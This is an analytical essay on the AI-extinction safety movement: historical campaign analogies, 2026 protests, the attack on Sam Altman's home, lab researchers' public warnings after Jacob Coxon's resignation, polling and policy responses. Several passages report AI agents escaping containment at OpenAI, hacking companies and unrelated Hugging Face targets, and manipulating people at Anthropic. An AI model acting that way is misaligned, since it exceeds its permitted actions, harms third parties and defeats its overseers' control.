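The British campaign to abolish the slave trade sought support from Parliament and the public at the same time. William Wilberforce argued for abolition in the House of Commons, Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved himself, toured the country with his autobiography. The campaign also printed thousands of copies of a diagram showing how slavers packed people into a ship. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to roughly 4% of the population of Great Britain.

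That year the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure. Then war with revolutionary France made popular movements look subversive, and the campaign was mostly inactive for about a decade. In 1806 abolitionists got a bill through Parliament that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to enemy colonies. They presented it as a war measure, although it ended much of the trade. Parliament banned the rest in 1807. It took a slave revolt in Jamaica, an electoral reform and another wave of petitions before Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery, with £20 million in compensation for the owners.

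Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that abolitionists changed the public's mind very quickly. The great petitions did come only five years after the committee's first meeting. But the law took another fifteen years, and people who expect superintelligence soon don't think they have that long. Abolitionists could also describe harm that was already happening, while a campaign about extinction has to persuade people of a danger before it arrives.

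### Climate change

Scientists brought climate change to public attention, much as researchers did with AI. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to act on it. In the late 1990s Gallup found that nearly half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats thought the effects of warming had already started. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

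Fossil fuel companies had paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science, and people had come to associate climate change with prominent Democrats such as Al Gore. More Americans worried about it than before, but supporters of climate action could now pass major laws only when their own party was in power.

The split was narrower in other countries. In a British survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, 82% of people called climate change an important issue, as did 74% of 2019 Conservative voters.

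Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group must avoid polarisation "at all costs". It may not be able to, because by September 2026 American liberals were already much more likely than conservatives to worry about extinction from AI.

### Same-sex marriage

In 1996, 27% of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. On a single day in November 2004, voters in eleven states banned them. Support passed 50% in 2011 and reached 60% in 2015, the year the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide.

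Campaigners for same-sex marriage won court cases and, after many defeats, state referendums, but much of the persuasion happened in private. As more gay people came out, more Americans learned they had a gay friend or relative. When Pew asked people in 2013 why they had come to support same-sex marriage, about a third said they knew someone gay. Younger voters, who were more supportive, were also replacing older ones.

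An AI researcher who tells her family that she is frightened might persuade them in a similar way, because they trust her. But meeting a gay couple can correct a false belief about gay people, while hearing from a frightened researcher shows only that her fear is sincere. Same-sex marriage also took nothing from most of its opponents, whereas a halt to AI development would cost companies and investors a great deal. In that respect, AI campaigners are closer to the abolitionists.

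### Insiders and protesters

Most people who worked on AI safety tried to gain influence by taking jobs in labs, governments and think tanks. Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI testing institute, parts of the European Union's AI Act, and the computing power that labs set aside for safety research. President Trump then revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. A government can easily undo such gains if few voters know about them.

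The insider approach can still work. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the British non-profit ControlAI used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. ControlAI has also started paying for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

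A small number of people have protested in the streets over AI risk. PauseAI, which began in 2023, forbids its members to break the law, while Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week, had been to a brief PauseAI protest and thought it was too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that pressuring a company meant coming every day and "actually being annoying". The strikes got press coverage, but no lab stopped its work.

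The protests of 2026 were larger, though still small for a national movement. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the two most recent turnouts in the table below. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) describes the protest at Anthropic's stock market debut, and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covers a walkout that reached 50 American cities and campuses.

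| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| February | March in London | About 300 |
| March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 20 October | National walkout, at OpenAI's San Francisco office | About two dozen |
| November | Outside Anthropic | More than 100 |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

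PauseAI called the November rally its largest yet. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had said the crowds in earlier years were small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

We may learn little about crowds of this size from research on protest. *Protest movements*, Social Change Lab's review of the evidence, mostly covers movements with at least 1,000 active participants in Western democracies. A critic complained that the review was unclear about which sort of protest it referred to. If researchers mainly study movements that grew large, they will miss the small ones that people forgot and overestimate how effective protest is.

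### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

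Many people online cheered the attack, often under their own names. They joked mostly about a billionaire getting what he deserved, which suggests that the attack appealed to a hatred of technology executives that has little to do with extinction. Details of the accused man's mental health emerged in court in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

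Simpson and colleagues' results don't imply that an attack like this helps moderate groups, because participants in their experiments read about two separate organisations, whereas this suspect had spent time on a moderate group's own server. Nobody has measured how the attack affected support for PauseAI.

Critics of talk about extinction can argue that it will lead some people to violence. The publication Transformer answers that decades of dire climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives. Whichever side is right, campaigners can avoid violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down the labs a "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the words.

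### The case for a mass movement

Social Change Lab argues that social movements suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably, and that they could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public already wants. The industry can outspend safety groups many times over in elections and lobbying, but it has fewer voters. Some critics of AI's present harms have reached a similar conclusion. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Amba Kak says the institute had concentrated on government policy, and that this approach will fail unless people build power from below.

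Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. This shows that organised groups can change policy, but the count leaves out groups that achieved nothing, so it doesn't show how likely a new group is to succeed.

### The case against one

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, made the opposite case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that movements need a simple demand they can keep for years, while good AI policy changes with the technology. If campaigners had united behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Campaigners also can't tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk the way road safety campaigners can count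 deaths.

A movement that can't measure its progress may drift towards whatever its members care about most. Leicht expects anger at technology companies, environmental worries and fear of unemployment to become its main concerns, because these are easier to campaign on. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do nothing about loss of control over AI.

Leicht's point about demands applies to some more than others. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 tied its ban to scientific agreement and public support, so new models don't make that demand obsolete. Movements can also survive a change of goal. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, Nigel Farage won back many of the same voters with a campaign against immigration. Leicht would still doubt that a movement of this kind produces careful policy.

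Leicht also fears that organised support will make genuine support look fake. In July 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed public opposition to the ban was spontaneous, and that they might have ignored it if safety groups had organised it. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, dismissed the September protests as manufactured on a conservative website. One hostile article doesn't show that legislators agree, and legislators can check national polls to see whether people other than the protesters are worried.

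Leicht's last objection is guilt by association. He accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart. AI safety groups share donors, friends and vocabulary, and most people have heard of none of them. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* similarly argued that PauseAI and PauseAI US, which are separate organisations, will be judged by each other's actions unless one changes its name. This objection fits the experiments well, and it is a good reason for moderate and confrontational groups to keep their names, money and staff separate. It is a weaker argument against protesting at all, since people who are frightened enough will protest anyway.

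Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists, workers or the young, instead of one broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has supported laws against images of child sexual abuse.

### Would a coalition dilute the claim or carry it?

Messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, so campaigners have a reason to work with people who worry about jobs or children. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that such people are talking about what they feel now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

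Two protests in late 2026 differed in whether their organisers raised extinction alongside other complaints about AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* advertised the October walkout with lab researchers' warnings about extinction and complaints about lost jobs, surveillance and the climate. The walkout's partners included a nurses' union, the Women's March and climate groups. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for the December march in London, listed misinformation, copyright theft, surveillance and data centres but never mentioned extinction. Mills reports that some marchers brought it up themselves, with placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

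Allies can also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor grasp of the subject would overwhelm an alliance, and gave the water used by data centres as an example. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* replies that experts who rush to correct people about data centres do more harm than good, because they sound like an elite once again telling the public that it is stupid. It still recommends that experts correct mistakes, but without dismissing the wider complaint that the companies don't care about the places where they build.

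A coalition's demands probably matter more than what its leaflets emphasise. Quakers, politicians and former slaves opposed the slave trade for different reasons, but they all wanted the same law. A freeze on AI development could serve a nurse worried about her job as well as someone worried about extinction. A pause in building data centres would help both a little, by limiting the computing power available to labs. A law on chatbots for children might be worth having, but it would do almost nothing to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement's varied groups hold together because they share an overall goal, and wonders whether people worried about AI could ever agree on one.

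Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in joining the two causes. He has spent his career attacking the power of billionaires, and in February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. He thus brought the extinction claim to Congress without weakening it. But he is one of the best-known figures on the American left, so conservatives may find the claim harder to accept from him.

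## What happened when AI researchers spoke out in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Over the next three days, several current and recent employees of the labs wrote that he was right. By the end of the week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. The warnings reached a far larger audience than any earlier ones, although several of the best-known speakers had been giving them for years.

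### The months before the thread

Coxon's thread followed four months of trouble with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) give a timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic an agent manipulated people. OpenAI disclosed the attacks late that month. In August, outside investigators showed that the attacks had been worse than the company first implied.

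The two labs' disclosures provided several concrete examples of AI escaping human control. According to PBS, the labs made them about a week apart, and both paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

OpenAI's leaders spoke up before Coxon did. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, describes a weekend of worried posts from the company on 5 and 6 September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and how badly the world had prepared for it. Newton thought people should take these warnings seriously but understood why many did not, since a company that warns about its own product may be advertising it or seeking rules that favor it.

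### Seven posts and the replies

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such technology, and wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. Coxon left the industry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he urged other staff to rethink their work too.

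Zeteo reproduced some of the replies with the time of each.

| Speaker | Employer | Time since Coxon's first post | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | 1 hour 23 minutes | The chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade is above 10% |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | 4 hours 38 minutes | He has no figure for extinction, but finds the pace "frankly terrifying" |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | 16 hours 11 minutes | Coxon's view is common among her peers, and no viable scientific plan exists yet |
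| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | 21 hours 20 minutes | He would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |

Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years and that senior staff were generally more concerned than junior staff, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

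Two veteran researchers also spoke out. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, who had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented these statements as support for Coxon, though Christiano warned of losing control, which people might survive.

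### What the speakers had to lose

Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI. His short stay also hurt his credibility somewhat. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer's six weeks differs from Coxon's four months, and neither figure includes Coxon's earlier years at OpenAI.

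Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Wang and Thomas still worked at Anthropic and could in principle have lost their jobs, but the danger was probably small. An Anthropic employee had said in 2025 that calling for a long global moratorium had done little harm to their social standing at work, and Hubinger had kept a senior post despite giving similar warnings. Wolfe worked at OpenAI, but its chief scientist had published his own warning only days before. Wang and some others said they were writing in a personal capacity.

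People outside the labs had less at stake. Turner had already left, and Hinton had resigned from Google three years earlier so he could speak freely. Senator Ted Cruz risked annoying a president of his own party when he called the danger "scary as hell". He had previously argued that AI regulation would put the United States behind China, and his remark did not commit him to dropping that view.

Amodei had the most money at stake, as his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A chief executive who says his product may be dangerous could frighten investors or convince them it is very powerful.

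### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must make AI more capable at a slower rate. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had hacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

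He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it might otherwise be illegal for competitors to coordinate.
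3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. In his view, studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He argued that by 2026 researchers could use an extra year or two well, because they could learn a great deal from current models.

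The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared Coxon's text with Amodei's and found that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Coxon also objected to private companies making such decisions, but Amodei's first step lets outsiders observe while Anthropic still sets its own pace.

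According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should set its own speed limit. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. A limit on every lab's speed can protect whichever lab is ahead. Amodei himself said that one advantage of coordination was that labs would gain time without losing their commercial position.

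### Old views, hidden views and new evidence

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had hidden, and paddo agreed. But the speakers may never have hidden their views, in which case only the audience changed, or they may recently have become more worried.

| Explanation | What we should find | Best examples |
|---|---|---|
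| Only attention changed | The same people had given the same warning before | Hubinger, Hinton |
| Preference cascade | People had long been afraid, and spoke once others had | Possibly Wang and Thomas |
| New evidence | People had recently become more afraid | Amodei, possibly Christiano |

Hubinger is the clearest example of a researcher repeating a view he had long held. Newton quotes a talk Hubinger gave in 2022, before Claude existed, in which he guessed that an AI placed in a situation where it thought it could kill us "just murders us". Newton credits the Washington Post with noticing that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years. Hinton had expressed doubts about controlling AI in 2015 and, after leaving Google, put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. His September estimate of 10% was, if anything, slightly lower.

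Amodei is the clearest case of new evidence changing someone's position, at least by his own account. He had acknowledged serious risks for years but opposed slowing down, and he named two recent developments that had changed his mind. The OpenAI posts also suggest that recent events had changed some people's views before Coxon wrote anything.

It is harder to establish that people were hiding their views. Coxon alleged that executives voiced fear in private and chose calmer words for the press. Wang said that her peers commonly shared his view, and Thomas said that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Both statements are consistent with Coxon's allegation, but a fear can be common inside a company without anyone hiding it. Axios reports that dozens of people at the labs had sounded "increasingly spooked" in conversations with its journalists over a period of months. The fact that they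 told reporters things they did not post under their own names supports the idea of a cascade, though their growing worry also supports the idea of new evidence.

The order of the posts also fits a cascade. Wolfe was replying to Hubinger's post, and Hubinger, Wang and Turner were replying to Coxon's. A milder remark is much safer to make just after a senior colleague has put the chance of extinction above 10%. However, people on X usually join a conversation by replying to someone, so the same pattern would appear even if everyone who replied had already been ready to speak.

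Any cascade was small. Zeteo listed nine people, including Coxon, while more than a thousand lab employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. The nine went further than that letter, which made a milder request and did not require signers to say that AI might kill everybody. But a few statements from a workforce of thousands can't show that most employees had been hiding the same fear.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, suggests something close to the opposite of a preference cascade. He thinks Coxon's claim is preposterous and that people in the labs have absorbed it from those around them. If so, the people who agreed with Coxon were conforming, and the colleagues who kept quiet that week were the doubters. The labs did have some doubters. An OpenAI employee had written in 2025 that the odds of extinction in the next few decades were "tiny".

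Researchers could separate these explanations with anonymous surveys that asked lab staff the same questions before and after September. In a pure preference cascade, private estimates of risk would stay level while public statements multiplied. If new evidence led people to speak out, private estimates would have risen over the summer, most of all among people who had studied the incidents. Researchers could also search each speaker's earlier posts and talks for similar statements, and ask the speakers whether they had ever drafted such a post and decided not to publish it.

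### Why so many people noticed

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Coxon was more junior than some who had resigned before him, and his argument was hardly new. A view is one appearance on a screen, so fewer than 169 million people read his post, but the difference between the three is still very large.

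Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. When Hinton left Google, few people had an opinion about data centres. Opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. Governors who had welcomed the industry, including Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, had moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies were more willing to believe the worst about them.

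Opposition to data centres can't be the whole explanation, because it was already strong in July, when "Pacing the Frontier" had far less effect. By September people also knew more about the hacking incidents and had just read OpenAI's warnings.

The replies from Coxon's colleagues probably made a difference too. paddo points out that nobody at the labs had publicly endorsed the earlier resignations, but this time a serving head of alignment science confirmed the claim and put a number on it. When Zeteo copied Hubinger's reply, it had 40.2 million views, and the post he was answering had 24.1 million. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

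Luck may explain some of the rest. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the process by which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A trivial event, such as an early repost by an influential account, can start one. Cascades can spread true or false claims, so 169 million views are not evidence about the danger. Interconnects likewise argues that circumstances had changed more than the message, and that fear is the simplest story to spread.

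The publicity was at least partly planned. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, calls it an apparently coordinated effort. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. People who resign publicly often brief a journalist first. The timing shows that Coxon planned his exit, but it doesn't explain why people at the labs agreed with him.

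### The POLITICO poll

POLITICO surveyed more than 2,000 American adults in mid-September, within about a week of the thread. Most headlines used the figure in the title of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). According to Landymore, that 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

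The 63% isn't comparable with the 27% of voters who told The Argument in late spring that extinction was likely, because the questions were worded differently. Someone who puts the chance at 20% might call it moderate but would not call it likely. YouGov found 53% in October 2025 with a third wording. Public fear may well have jumped in September, but these polls can't show it because none asked the same question just before and just after the thread.

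YouGov asked one question in both 2023 and 2026, and concern about extinction rose among liberals between the two polls. The polls are too far apart to isolate the effect of one week.

Question wording also affects how divided the parties look. In the POLITICO poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, a gap of 10 points. A few days later, YouGov asked whether the risks of AI were very serious, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points. Members of both parties accept that something terrible is possible, but Democrats are much more likely to treat it as urgent.

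In POLITICO's poll, 48% said AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development. Harris voters favored a pause over continuing to build AI for its benefits by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters did so by 44% to 40%. The Quinnipiac University Poll also offered a slowdown as a middle option, and only 30% wanted companies to stop. Many of those who chose a pause in the POLITICO poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

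### Does extinction talk serve the industry?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their technology sound valuable and encourages strict rules, which rich companies could follow more easily than new competitors. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) noted that the subject had returned to the news just as the labs were about to sell shares. The public was less suspicious, and only 26% in the POLITICO poll thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

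The charge that these warnings are marketing is weakest against individual researchers. Coxon denied in the thread that the fear was a marketing stunt, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. His OpenAI equity weakens that defense, but he had accused both companies of recklessness. Hubinger was giving the same warning when Anthropic had no product to sell. Saying that the company had no plan for controlling its future products was also unlikely to attract customers.

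The charge is stronger against the companies, which can profit from warnings even when they are sincere. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still objected to trusting him with so much power. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record sum, so the warnings evidently did not frighten investors off. This fits the theory that talk of danger impresses investors, but they may instead have ignored the talk and looked at the company's revenue.

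A better test of the marketing theory is whether companies accept measures that hurt them more than their competitors. Anthropic gave up little by committing to outside evaluators, whereas a company that delays a new model gives up a lot. Internal documents could also show whether executives express the same fears when no customer or official is listening. Coxon claims that they sound more frightened in private, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

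### From "could" to a date

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing what they consider possible, and did not predict that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

Some reports also changed the dates. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to about 2036. Axios introduced him as one of three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and paddo's summary put his figure at more than 10% "this decade", though the article itself quoted him correctly. The same probability is far more alarming when the deadline is about six years earlier. Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", but Wolfe, one of the nine, had said he did not know what probability to put on extinction.

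Axios also said that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. That is hard to reconcile with Marks's "next few years", which appears in the same article, or with Christiano's "very near term". The speakers disagreed about dates, and short news items tend to reduce such differences to a single date.

A more basic objection is that the estimates have little support. Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgment, and he published no calculation. Axios conceded that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise", though it said people who had seen unreleased models deserved a hearing. Hamiel recommended a rebuttal by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist long sceptical of the labs' claims. One of Fortune's AI reporters complained that these doomsday posts leave readers anxious and unsure what to do (Fortune, 2026).

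Benthall asked for more precise terms. He defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that thing is. In the September posts, the exposure was clearly everybody, but "AI" is a vague name for a hazard, and nobody had estimated the vulnerability. He also wondered what outcome could be "similarly bad" to extinction. His other questions are fair, but safety researchers have an answer to this one. They usually mean that people survive but permanently lose control.

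The lack of a calculation doesn't show that the true figure is low, though. Someone who calls extinction preposterous is also making a judgment about an event with no precedent. Amodei's forecast about a swarm seizing the internet is easier to check than most, because he gave a mechanism and a period of 6 to 12 months. But he said only that a swarm could become capable of it, so a year without such a seizure would not prove him wrong. To check the forecast, testers would have to measure what agents can do in a closed network.

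### Washington's response

Politicians reacted within days. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack on 10 September. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the law required safeguards and testing. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place (Fortune, 2026).

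The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and instruct the government to seek international agreements. Sanders had been working on the bill before Coxon resigned, so the thread did not cause it, though it may have drawn attention to it. Newton doubted that the bill would reach the president's desk.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. They also report that slightly less than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than thought it highly important to keep AI under human control.

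On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI attended the meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg spoke at the meeting about the need for public confidence in the technology, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

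Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did acknowledge that the most advanced AI needs special checks. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended measures similar to his outside evaluators, and he praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the accord didn't slow anyone down, and it left the companies to enforce their own promises.

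The midterm elections on 3 November gave voters who feared extinction little chance to express that view. Data centres were an issue in several important races, but these voters might have had to choose between two candidates who never mentioned extinction.

### What the labs did in November

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was still outlining what a law might contain. He wanted it to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside each lab. He also wanted it to set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to regulate the overall pace of progress. He continued to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

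This time he also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. The company also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Unlike signing an open letter, these steps directly slowed Anthropic's own work, though only modestly, since smaller-scale research went on. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

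On the same day, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal depends on other labs agreeing, so OpenAI can support it without having to slow down alone.

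Labs would also need a way to measure how capable a model is. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that a lab could easily game it. Three months after Coxon's resignation, the two rival labs were publicly discussing how to limit their own products but had not agreed to any limits.
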